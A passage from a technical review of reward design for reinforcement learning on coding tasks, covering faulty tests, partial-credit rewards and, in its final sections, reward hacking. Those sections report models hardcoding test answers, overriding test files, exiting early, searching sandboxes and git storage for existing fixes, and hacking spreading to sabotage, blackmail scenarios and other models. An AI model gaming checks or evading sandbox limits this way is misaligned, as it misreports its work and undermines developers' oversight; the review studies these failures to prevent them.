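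The experiment was also unlikely to find a large effect, because training raised scores by only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems and by less than 2 on HumanEval+. The data barely rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be over a third of the average gain. The result is good evidence that mildly faulty tests do little harm in a short run with a small model, but a longer run in which the model learns more could turn out differently.

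### Adding errors at a known rate

Other researchers start with accurate verdicts and deliberately change some of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped each verdict independently, with five runs per setting. Let a be the share of wrong programs that pass and b the share of correct programs that fail. A correct program then has an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong program has an average reward of a. The difference between them is

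$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If J is positive, correct programs still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, and training should move in the right direction, but more slowly than with perfect tests. If J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness. If J is negative, training favors wrong programs.

The results broadly followed this prediction, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. With accurate verdicts, the model reached a pass@1 of 20.8%. With J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

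The formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of better tests. J is about 0.67 for the original CodeContests tests and 0.80 for the revised ones, based on the rates that Cai and colleagues measured for both. If all the errors were random, their revision would strengthen the average signal by about a fifth. That would speed up learning, but it might make little difference to how well the model performs at the end of a long training run.

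Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that the pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, using the share of tests passed as the reward, and drew new errors each time a problem came up. In the mildest pattern, an error flipped every result for a whole group of attempts. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with accurate rewards. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The true loss at 20% could be larger than one point, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

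With a 10% error rate, four patterns gave different results:

| What flips together | Best share of tests passed on new problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing (accurate rewards) | 0.900 |
| All results for a whole group of attempts | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so a flip rate of 20% leaves 60% of the signal. Flipping a single attempt's reward changes the ranking within the group. In the Backspace example, two of eight attempts pass and each gets an advantage of +1.73. If one wrong attempt also passes, all three get +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong program along with the correct ones.

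Most patterns had only two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish a reply with a code block, because the penalty for omitting one stayed accurate throughout. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In a mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

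### Random errors and exploitable errors

Real test suites repeat the same errors rather than making new random ones each time. If a weak suite for Backspace accepts a program that only checks whether s ends with t, it will accept that program every time. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the program is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce responses with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

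Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained a policy on arithmetic problems with a grader that accepted any answer with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", pass@1 was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. When it was the opening word "Certainly", pass@1 leveled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a feature that got answers accepted only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the feature and how much advantage it brought.

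Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell. They did only one run per judge, so this doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting particular mistakes.

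Zhang's false positives were systematic, but their share of the rewards didn't grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps in new runs with the other two models. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program. A likely reason the policy didn't exploit the tests more as training went on is that each weakness was specific to one problem. Checking only the end of a string might earn reward on Backspace, but it wouldn't help on a problem about prime numbers, so it would get less reinforcement than a trick that works on many problems.

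This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies, but the evidence for it is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The review covered work up to September 2026 and found no training studies of faulty rewards for agents. *Arctic-SWE* appeared the following month.

### Easy and hard problems

The effect of an error also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones at random. On a very hard problem, all eight attempts may be wrong. Perfect tests would reject them all and the policy wouldn't change. The imperfect tests accept at least one in 57% of such groups, and if exactly one passes, that wrong program gets an advantage of +2.65. False negatives make no difference in these groups, but they are harmful when the policy finds a rare solution,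 because they can remove the only useful example.

On a very easy problem, all eight attempts may be correct. False positives then have no effect because there are no incorrect programs to accept, but the tests reject at least one correct program in 57% of these groups. If they reject exactly one, that program gets a normalized advantage of −2.65.

This may be another reason Zhang found so little harm. About half of the attempts in the main experiment passed both sets of tests, so a wrong program that earned a reward usually had correct ones in its group. But in about 12% of the groups with any reward, every rewarded program failed the extra tests. Such groups should be more common on hard contest problems, where most of the rewarded programs can be wrong.

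A developer can often find the worst test suites before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which problems would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. About half of the rewards for programs that failed the extra tests came from 18 of the 250 test suites, so repairing a few suites could remove much of the error. The check can't reveal tricks that the policy discovers later, so a developer would have to repeat it during training.

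## Should a program that passes some of the tests get some of the reward?

On hard problems, a binary reward throws away a lot of information. If every attempt in a group fails, the policy doesn't change, however close some attempts came. Partial credit would let such a group update the policy, but the update helps only if programs that pass more tests are closer to being correct, and often they aren't.

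### The main scoring rules

With $s_k(y)$ again equal to 1 if program y passes test k and 0 otherwise, the pass rate over K tests is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y).$$

The pass-rate reward is r(y) itself, while the binary reward is 0 unless r(y) = 1.

CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF, all from 2022 and 2023, gave each kind of failure a fixed value instead:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} v_1, & \text{if the program doesn't compile,} \\ v_2, & \text{if it crashes,} \\ v_3, & \text{if it runs but fails a test,} \\ 1, & \text{if it passes every test,} \end{cases} \qquad v_1 < v_2 < v_3 < 1.$$

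This rule gives a program credit for running even if it does nothing useful, which may be why RLTF mainly reduced compile errors and crashes.

A developer can also give each test a weight $w_k$, with larger weights for harder tests:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Li and colleagues trace this idea to MiMo, a 2025 model from Xiaomi whose developers grouped tests by difficulty. They also describe a two-stage scheme from DELTA, a 2025 study of synthetic tasks. The scheme used the pass rate as the reward at first and later switched to the binary reward.

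### Four wrong programs and ten tests

Suppose a test suite for Backspace has ten tests. The answer is YES for three of them and NO for seven, and two of the seven use very long strings. The policy makes four attempts:

- The brute-force program tries every combination of key presses. It gets the eight short tests right and runs out of time on the two long ones.
- The letter-order program prints YES if the letters of t appear in s in the same order. It gets all three YES tests right, but only two of the NO tests.
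- The backward program works from the ends of the strings, like the correct solution, but doesn't check whether s has run out of letters. It crashes whenever the answer is NO, so it passes three tests.
- The last program doesn't compile.

| Program | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage with binary reward | Pass-rate reward | Advantage with pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.37 |
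| Letter order | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.34 |
| Backward | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.34 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.37 |

The binary reward doesn't change the policy. The pass-rate reward makes brute force more likely and the backward program less likely, even though one extra check would make the backward program correct and the brute-force program needs a different algorithm.

Weighting the tests can't reverse this order, because brute force passes every test that the backward program passes. Fixed values for each kind of failure would penalize the backward program too, since it crashes.

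Adding a correct fifth attempt doesn't remove the problem. The binary reward would then give the correct program an advantage of +2.00 and every wrong one −0.50. The pass-rate reward would give the correct program +1.35 and the brute-force one +0.79, so training would reinforce both.

### A controlled comparison

The example shows that partial credit can mislead, but not how often it does in real training. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward* (May 2026), Li and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the reward. They used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set had 3,521 problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and the test set had 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step.

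The team used GRPO for all three models and repeated the comparison with RLOO for the DeepSeek model. The scores are averages over the test problems:

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
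| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

At pass@1, the two rewards perform almost equally except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward leads by 2.2 points. At pass@16, the binary reward leads in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so no single gap of this size is convincing. But the binary reward's consistent lead at pass@16 suggests that training on pass rate may slightly narrow the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts.

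With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but the run with the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, probably because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of four programs passes a single test out of ten and the others pass none, GRPO gives that program an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed all ten. RLOO gives it an advantage of 0.1, compared with 1 for passing all ten.

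By the end of training, the two versions of the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, one with binary rewards and one with pass-rate rewards, solved nearly the same problems. Their results matched on 97% of the training set, counting a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. On the test set, the binary version alone solved 15 problems, and the pass-rate version alone solved 8.

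More elaborate schemes did no better. With the same model and algorithm, Li and colleagues sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by the pass rates of three models, including the DeepSeek 7B model itself. They gave the harder tests more weight, which produced a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. MiMo's developers haven't published all the details of their method, so the experiment doesn't show how well MiMo's own weights work. Switching from the pass rate to the binary reward after 256 steps gave 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the binary reward throughout.

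### Which way do the updates point?

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that most programs pass either all the tests or none, which would make the two rewards nearly identical. In groups where the pass-rate rewards differed, 47.2% of the attempts scored strictly between 0 and 1.

They then examined the direction of the updates with a gradient probe. They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate run and picked tasks on which all 16 attempts had failed. For each task, they had DeepSeek-R1 write a program that passed every test, which was possible for 392 tasks. This reference solution, $y^*$, was never part of the model's training. The probe makes one small update from the group's attempts $y_i$ and their advantages $A_i$:

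$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η is a small step size, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes y when given task x. The result of interest is how much the update changes the log-probability of the reference solution:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

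If Δ is positive, the model has become more likely to write the reference solution. With a binary reward, Δ is exactly 0 for these groups. With the pass-rate reward, Δ clustered tightly around 0, so the extra updates barely moved the model toward the reference. When the team added a reworded version of the reference solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1, Δ became clearly more positive under both rewards.

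The experiment's design partly produces that last contrast, because reinforcing a paraphrase of a program also makes the program itself more likely. The probe also tracks only one correct solution per task, so it would miss progress toward a different one. Still, if the pass rate were a good guide to correctness, the updates should have moved toward the reference solution more often than they did.

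Repeating the probe with one attempt at a time suggests why. In a random sample of 20 tasks, many groups contained some attempts that pushed the model toward the reference and others that pushed it away, and these effects largely canceled out.

DeepSeek-R1 then compared each failed program with the reference solution. Li and colleagues counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used a different main algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, as with brute force and the backward program.

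In one real case, a program had to find, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One solution multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each cell, which required enormous integers. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and earned more reward than a solution with a better method and a small logical error.

The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge model and its prompt. The share ranged from 21.5% to 41.9% with other prompts for DeepSeek-R1 or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Another result varied less. In 29% to 37% of the tasks that had both helpful and harmful programs, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

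### Correcting for easy tests

Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary*, agree that the raw pass rate is a poor reward, but they think partial success is useful if the tests have the right weights. Their method, VeRPO, starts from an analysis of easy tests. Let $p_{ij}$ be 1 if program i passes test j and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\rho_j$ be the share of the group's programs that pass test j. If the reward is the weighted sum of the tests passed, the group's average reward is

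$$\bar{R} = \sum_j w_j\, \rho_j.$$

Wang and colleagues point out that easy tests dominate this average when there are many of them. The consequence is clearer after subtracting the average from one program's reward:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,(p_{ij} - \rho_j).$$

A test that every program passes adds nothing to the advantage, because $p_{ij}$ and $\rho_j$ are both 1. But tests that nearly every program passes can together outweigh a hard one. Suppose a suite has 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 95%, and one hard test with a pass rate of 20%. A program passes 90 of the easy tests and the hard one. With equal weights, it loses 5 points on the easy tests, where the average program passes 95, and gains 0.8 on the hard one. Its advantage is −4.2, so training makes it less likely even though it solved the hard test.

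Many test suites consist mostly of easy tests. A test counts as easy for a model if over 80% of the model's programs pass it. Before training, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B on 53% of TACO problems, 58% of CodeContests problems and 57% of PrimeIntellect problems. Training makes the imbalance worse as tests of medium difficulty become easy.

VeRPO recalculates the weights for every group:

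$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat{N}(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat{N}(\rho_j) = \sum_{m} e^{-(\rho_j - \rho_m)^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, with α = 2 in the experiments. $\hat{N}$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so the 100 easy tests share the weight that one such test would have alone. σ controls how similar the pass rates have to be, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

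The example program's advantage would still be negative (−0.21) without the denominator, but becomes +0.53 with it. Giving this program a positive advantage assumes that passing one hard test is stronger evidence of progress than failing ten easy ones is of a mistake, which is plausible but won't always be true.

VeRPO then adds a binary reward for passing the whole suite. It multiplies this reward by 0.95 for every program the policy submits, which favors attempts that succeed sooner. The total advantage is the sum of the two parts, without division by the standard deviation.

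In the main experiment, on the 7,400 TACO problems, Qwen3-8B could submit up to four programs per attempt and saw the test results after each one. The table gives pass@1 on CodeElo, a benchmark of Codeforces problems, and on LiveCodeBench:

| Reward | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Weights for difficulty only | 35.2% | 30.3% |
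| VeRPO's weights | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Raw pass rate plus VeRPO's binary part | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% | 33.1% |

The full VeRPO method gained 8.8 points over standard GRPO on CodeElo, but about 3 of those points don't come from partial credit. VeRPO's binary part alone reached 34.7%, thanks to its preference for early success and perhaps its different way of calculating advantages. Adding the raw pass rate to the binary part raised the score by only one point, while adding partial credit with VeRPO's weights raised it by nearly six.

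Extra updates alone don't explain the improvement either. VeRPO reduced the share of groups with identical rewards from 60–70% to under 25%. Rewarding the raw pass rate also greatly reduced this share, but the CodeElo score fell.

The two papers agree about the raw pass rate but disagree about reweighting, and the setting may explain much of that disagreement. Averaged over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the binary reward by 3.1 points when the policy could revise its programs during training, but by only 1.3 points with a single program per attempt, which is how Li and colleagues trained. With revisions, VeRPO scores each program separately, so it can distinguish useful drafts from useless ones within the same attempt, which a binary reward for the whole attempt can't do. A partly correct program is also more valuable when the policy has a chance to fix it.

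Li and colleagues also weighted tests differently from VeRPO. They fixed the weights before training and didn't correct for the number of easy tests. VeRPO's results come from one team and two Qwen models, and the method doesn't distinguish a slow algorithm from a small bug.

### How a mediocre solution can trap the policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theory of when partial credit slows learning. They study a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. Each possible output has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the outputs are unrelated to one another, training changes the score $z_y$ of output y at the rate

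$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar{R}\bigr),$$

where π(y) is the current probability of the output and $\bar{R}$ is the policy's average reward. An output gains quickly if it has a high reward or if the policy already produces it often.

Suppose the policy writes a correct program 0.1% of the time and gets a reward of 1, writes a brute-force program 10% of the time and gets 0.8, and otherwise gets 0. The average reward is about 0.08, so the correct program's score rises at a rate of 0.001 × 0.92 and the brute-force program's at 0.1 × 0.72, almost 80 times as fast. Soon the policy writes brute-force programs almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the correct program has only a small advantage, and its probability is tiny.

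Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct output is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre output the lowest reward is an "error" that can help, because the policy then avoids the delay and moves directly toward the correct output.

Partial credit need not cause a delay when a mediocre output resembles the best one, because making the mediocre output more likely also makes the best one more likely. For example, a program with the right algorithm and a small bug is a step toward the solution, while a brute-force program usually isn't.

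However, the theorem leaves out the main weakness of binary rewards because it assumes exact updates, in which even a very rare correct program has some influence. In real training, a policy that succeeds 0.1% of the time would produce no correct program in 98% of groups of 16, and with a binary reward the policy would learn nothing from those groups. Simulations with sampled outputs did show trends similar to the theorem's.

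The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit of 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other was binary, giving 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the binary reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. Exceptions included cases in which partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the binary reward failed. Because these were not programming tasks, the results are stronger evidence that partial credit can lead a model to learn only the easier part of a task than they are for any particular rule for code.

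### Credit for programs that merely run

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw an extreme version of the trap while training Qwen 3 4B to write Lua. They gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer, and 1 to programs that passed every test. The model learned to call its reply a "draft" and submit a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0".

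Printing a constant such as "0" can earn more on average than a serious attempt. Suppose a serious attempt is correct with probability p, which earns 1, and crashes or fails to compile with probability c, which earns 0. Otherwise it prints a wrong answer and earns 0.2. Its average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − c), while printing a constant always earns 0.2. The serious attempt earns more only if p is greater than c/4, so printing a constant is the better strategy on problems where crashes are more than four times as common as correct programs.

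| Reward | Lua version of LiveCodeBench | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The Codeforces gap is stronger evidence than the LiveCodeBench gap. Other runs with a binary reward and the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6% on LiveCodeBench, so part of the gap there may be chance. The team also tried rewarding programs that passed only the example tests in the prompt, but models tended to copy the expected answers into their code.

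### Looser tests instead of partial credit

Another way to make rewards less rare is to remove the most demanding tests and give full reward for passing the others. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) tried this with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. In each run, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test with an input length below a limit. The limits ranged from 100 to a million, and one run used all the tests. A low limit lets a brute-force program earn full reward.

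The final evaluation used complete test suites. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the 32B models solved almost the same share whichever limit they had trained with. Models trained with looser tests wrote more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, while those trained with stricter tests wrote more that crashed or gave wrong answers.

Two examples from the paper show how these effects can offset each other. On a problem about bars falling through a grid, the model trained with loose tests dropped a clever method and simulated the fall step by step. It succeeded in all five attempts, while the model trained with strict tests kept revising a fast but wrong method and never succeeded. On a problem about large palindromes, the model trained with loose tests ran out of time in all five attempts, while the one trained with strict tests found a fast algorithm once.

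A slow program may therefore still be fast enough for the limits of a particular problem. This complicates the classification by Li and colleagues, who counted every program that was too slow as harmful. But Zheng and colleagues found no overall gain from making the reward easier to earn, which agrees with the results for the pass rate. Rewarding speed beyond what the tests require is a separate choice.

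### Milestones in long tasks

The case for partial credit is stronger when a task consists of steps that any solution must complete. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The policy writes a program that loads a dataset, trains a model and saves predictions, which are scored with the competition's metric. A small policy's program often fails before saving any predictions, especially on tasks with images, where even loading the data can be difficult.

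A program that fails completely gets −10, and each milestone a program reaches, such as importing libraries, loading the data, building a model or training it, adds 0.1. To detect the milestones, a frozen copy of the original model adds print statements to the program, and the grader checks the output for the printed messages. The policy doesn't write these statements itself because it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything.

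The scale of the rewards matters too. A program that reaches five milestones and then fails gets −9.5, while valid predictions usually score between −1 and 1. The milestones help to rank failures, but reaching them earns much less than finishing the task. In the Lua experiment, by contrast, a program that only printed "0" earned a fifth of the full reward.

On three example tasks, average scores rose faster with milestone credit. One run on an image task never produced a valid solution, a failure that Yang and colleagues saw more often without the milestones. The result doesn't contradict the comparisons made with GRPO and RLOO, because three tasks are a small sample and Yang and colleagues trained with PPO, which uses a critic.

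### Choosing a reward

For contest problems with one program per attempt, the evidence favors the binary reward, as long as the policy solves a reasonable share of the problems at least occasionally. Rewarding the pass rate can speed up early training, which may help in a short run. Switching to the binary reward after the early steps did no harm in the one experiment that tested this on real contest problems.

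When the policy can revise its programs after seeing test results, weighted partial credit combined with a reward for passing every test has produced the best results so far. A developer using it should compare it with a binary reward that has the same turn discount and advantage calculation, because those two changes alone produced a third of VeRPO's gain on CodeElo.

If the policy almost never succeeds, a binary reward has almost nothing to reinforce. Using easier problems or rewarding milestones are reasonable alternatives. The milestones should be steps that a correct solution needs and that a trivial program can't fake. Their combined reward should be well below the reward for a complete solution.

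None of these experiments compared binary and pass-rate rewards on software repositories, where the raw pass rate has another flaw. On a task with 2 fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests, the medians in Scale-SWE, a patch that changes nothing would pass 97% of the tests. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests would fix this, but with two such tests, the only possible partial score is one half.

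## How do models earn reward without solving the task, and what prevents it?

Some wrong programs pass weak tests by accident, like the Backspace program that only checks whether s ends with t. The same mistake rarely earns reward on other problems. But a policy that hardcodes the answers to tests shown in the prompt can earn reward wherever such tests appear, so training reinforces hardcoding across many problems. Both kinds of program get the same verdict, so a developer has to look at how they passed to tell a mistake from reward hacking.

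On coding tasks, hacking takes four main forms:

- Fitting known tests: the program stores the expected answers and doesn't compute them.
- Altering the tests: the policy changes the tests, the problem or the way results are reported.
- Early exit: the program ends the run before the tests finish, and the grader records a success.
- Retrieval: the policy copies an existing solution from the project's later history, the internet or its own memory.

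A retrieved patch is usually correct, so better tests can't expose it.

### How hacking takes hold

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) uses a task simple enough that every hack can be detected. The policy must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For 3, 5 and 7 with a target of 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. One file contains the problem and another the test, and the policy can change both. The training reward depends on whether the test file reports success. A separate check of the answer against the original problem gives the true reward, which training never uses. An attempt is a hack if it passes the test file but fails this check.

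Only two of the eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the arithmetic even though the loophole was available.

The results changed when models first imitated solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test file, a common filtering practice, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after this imitation stage. But during reinforcement learning, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

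A result from population genetics, the Price equation, helps explain why so few examples matter. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. Let z be 1 if an attempt has some trait and 0 otherwise, and let R be its reward. In simplified form, the change in how common the trait is follows

$$\Delta \bar{z} \propto \text{Cov}(z, R).$$

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if it tends to accompany high reward, but if no attempt has the trait, its covariance with reward is zero and its frequency doesn't change. A model can learn its first few hacks by imitation, and GRPO gives a hack a large advantage when every other attempt in its group fails. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its frequency afterward better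 than the earlier frequency alone.

The hacking rate also depends on the share of hacks in the imitation set. With the set fixed at 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate leveled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were.

The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that a judge model classified as hacks rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models typically stored test answers on HumanEval, whereas on the arithmetic task they had mostly learned to override the test file, so something broader than a single trick had transferred. The percentages may exaggerate the change, since hacks would also make up a larger share of passes if a model solved fewer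 problems honestly.

### Solutions left in the environment

Repository tasks offer another shortcut, which is to find the existing fix, since someone has usually already written one. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for the fix even when it isn't there. Eight models attempted 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three times each. Gui had removed later commits, blocked the network and made the files read-only. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model still searched for an answer. Some began with the project's history, then searched Git's internal storage and finally the rest of the disk.

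MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed suspicious patterns on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, and Kimi K2.7 on one. Claude Opus 4.8, a separate baseline, showed one pattern across all 20 tasks, which Gui considers ordinary work because that task was to repair a build. Some of the other patterns, such as listing system directories, could also be innocent, and Gui doesn't give an overall rate of cheating. Gui concludes that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained.

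Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, measured actual rates on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. They removed later commits from every sandbox but varied the network access and the instructions. Three judge models read each attempt and voted on whether the agent had tried to retrieve or reconstruct the existing fix:

| Model | Condition | Tried a shortcut | Passed with help from one | Passed overall |
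|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network on | 60.7% | 35.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network off | 58.7% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network on, told to work independently | 14.2% | 2.9% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network on | 84.7% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network off | 83.3% | 18.6% | 75.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network on, told to work independently | 9.8% | 2.9% | 75.3% |
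| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network on | 90.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network off | 91.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network on, told to work independently | 13.8% | 5.7% | 76.9% |

Shortcuts helped Qwen3.8-Flash-Next pass in 72.1% of its attempts. Telling it to work independently lowered its pass rate by only 12.7 points, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks on its own. The standard instructions didn't forbid looking up the fix, and a programmer might reasonably do so. In training, though, the reward would reinforce searching for a fix over writing one, and searching is of little use on a new bug.

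On DeepSWE, between 55% and 89% of attempts under the standard instructions also included a shortcut, but no more than 7.7% passed with help from one. This is probably because its tasks are original, so there is less to find.

### Does hacking spread to other conduct?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. The models learned about possible hacks from their prompts or from synthetic documents, then trained in Anthropic's coding environments. Once they were hacking, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' goals. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow lesson to broad misconduct.

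*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three measures worked in that study: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still hacks, but it no longer defies its instructions by doing so, and the misconduct doesn't spread.

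Results outside Anthropic are mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and CodeContests problems. Hacking appeared consistently, but broader misconduct appeared only in some cases. One version of Olmo-7B framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario, yet gave misaligned answers to only a few percent of direct questions. GPT-OSS-120B barely changed when its prompt described the hacks, and never learned to hack when it had only the synthetic documents.

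Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that hacking was practically the only way to pass, and described the hacks in the prompt. They evaluated it for misconduct, including in scenarios where it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Misconduct increased as the model learned to hack. It didn't increase in runs where the model never learned to hack, or when the model trained on a version without loopholes. With an inoculation prompt, the hacking model scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

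Reward hacking can therefore spread to other misconduct, but this depends on the model, how it learns about the hacks and how misconduct is tested. Judging by its title, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found a case where hacking did not lead to egregious misalignment. These experiments also made hacks unusually easy for the models to discover, so their rates of misconduct don't predict what an ordinary training run would produce.

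Hacks can also pass between models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to fake test results supplied ten passing programs as examples for another model. Given these examples, Claude Opus 4.7 faked results in 84.9% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

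### Do models learn to seek reward itself?

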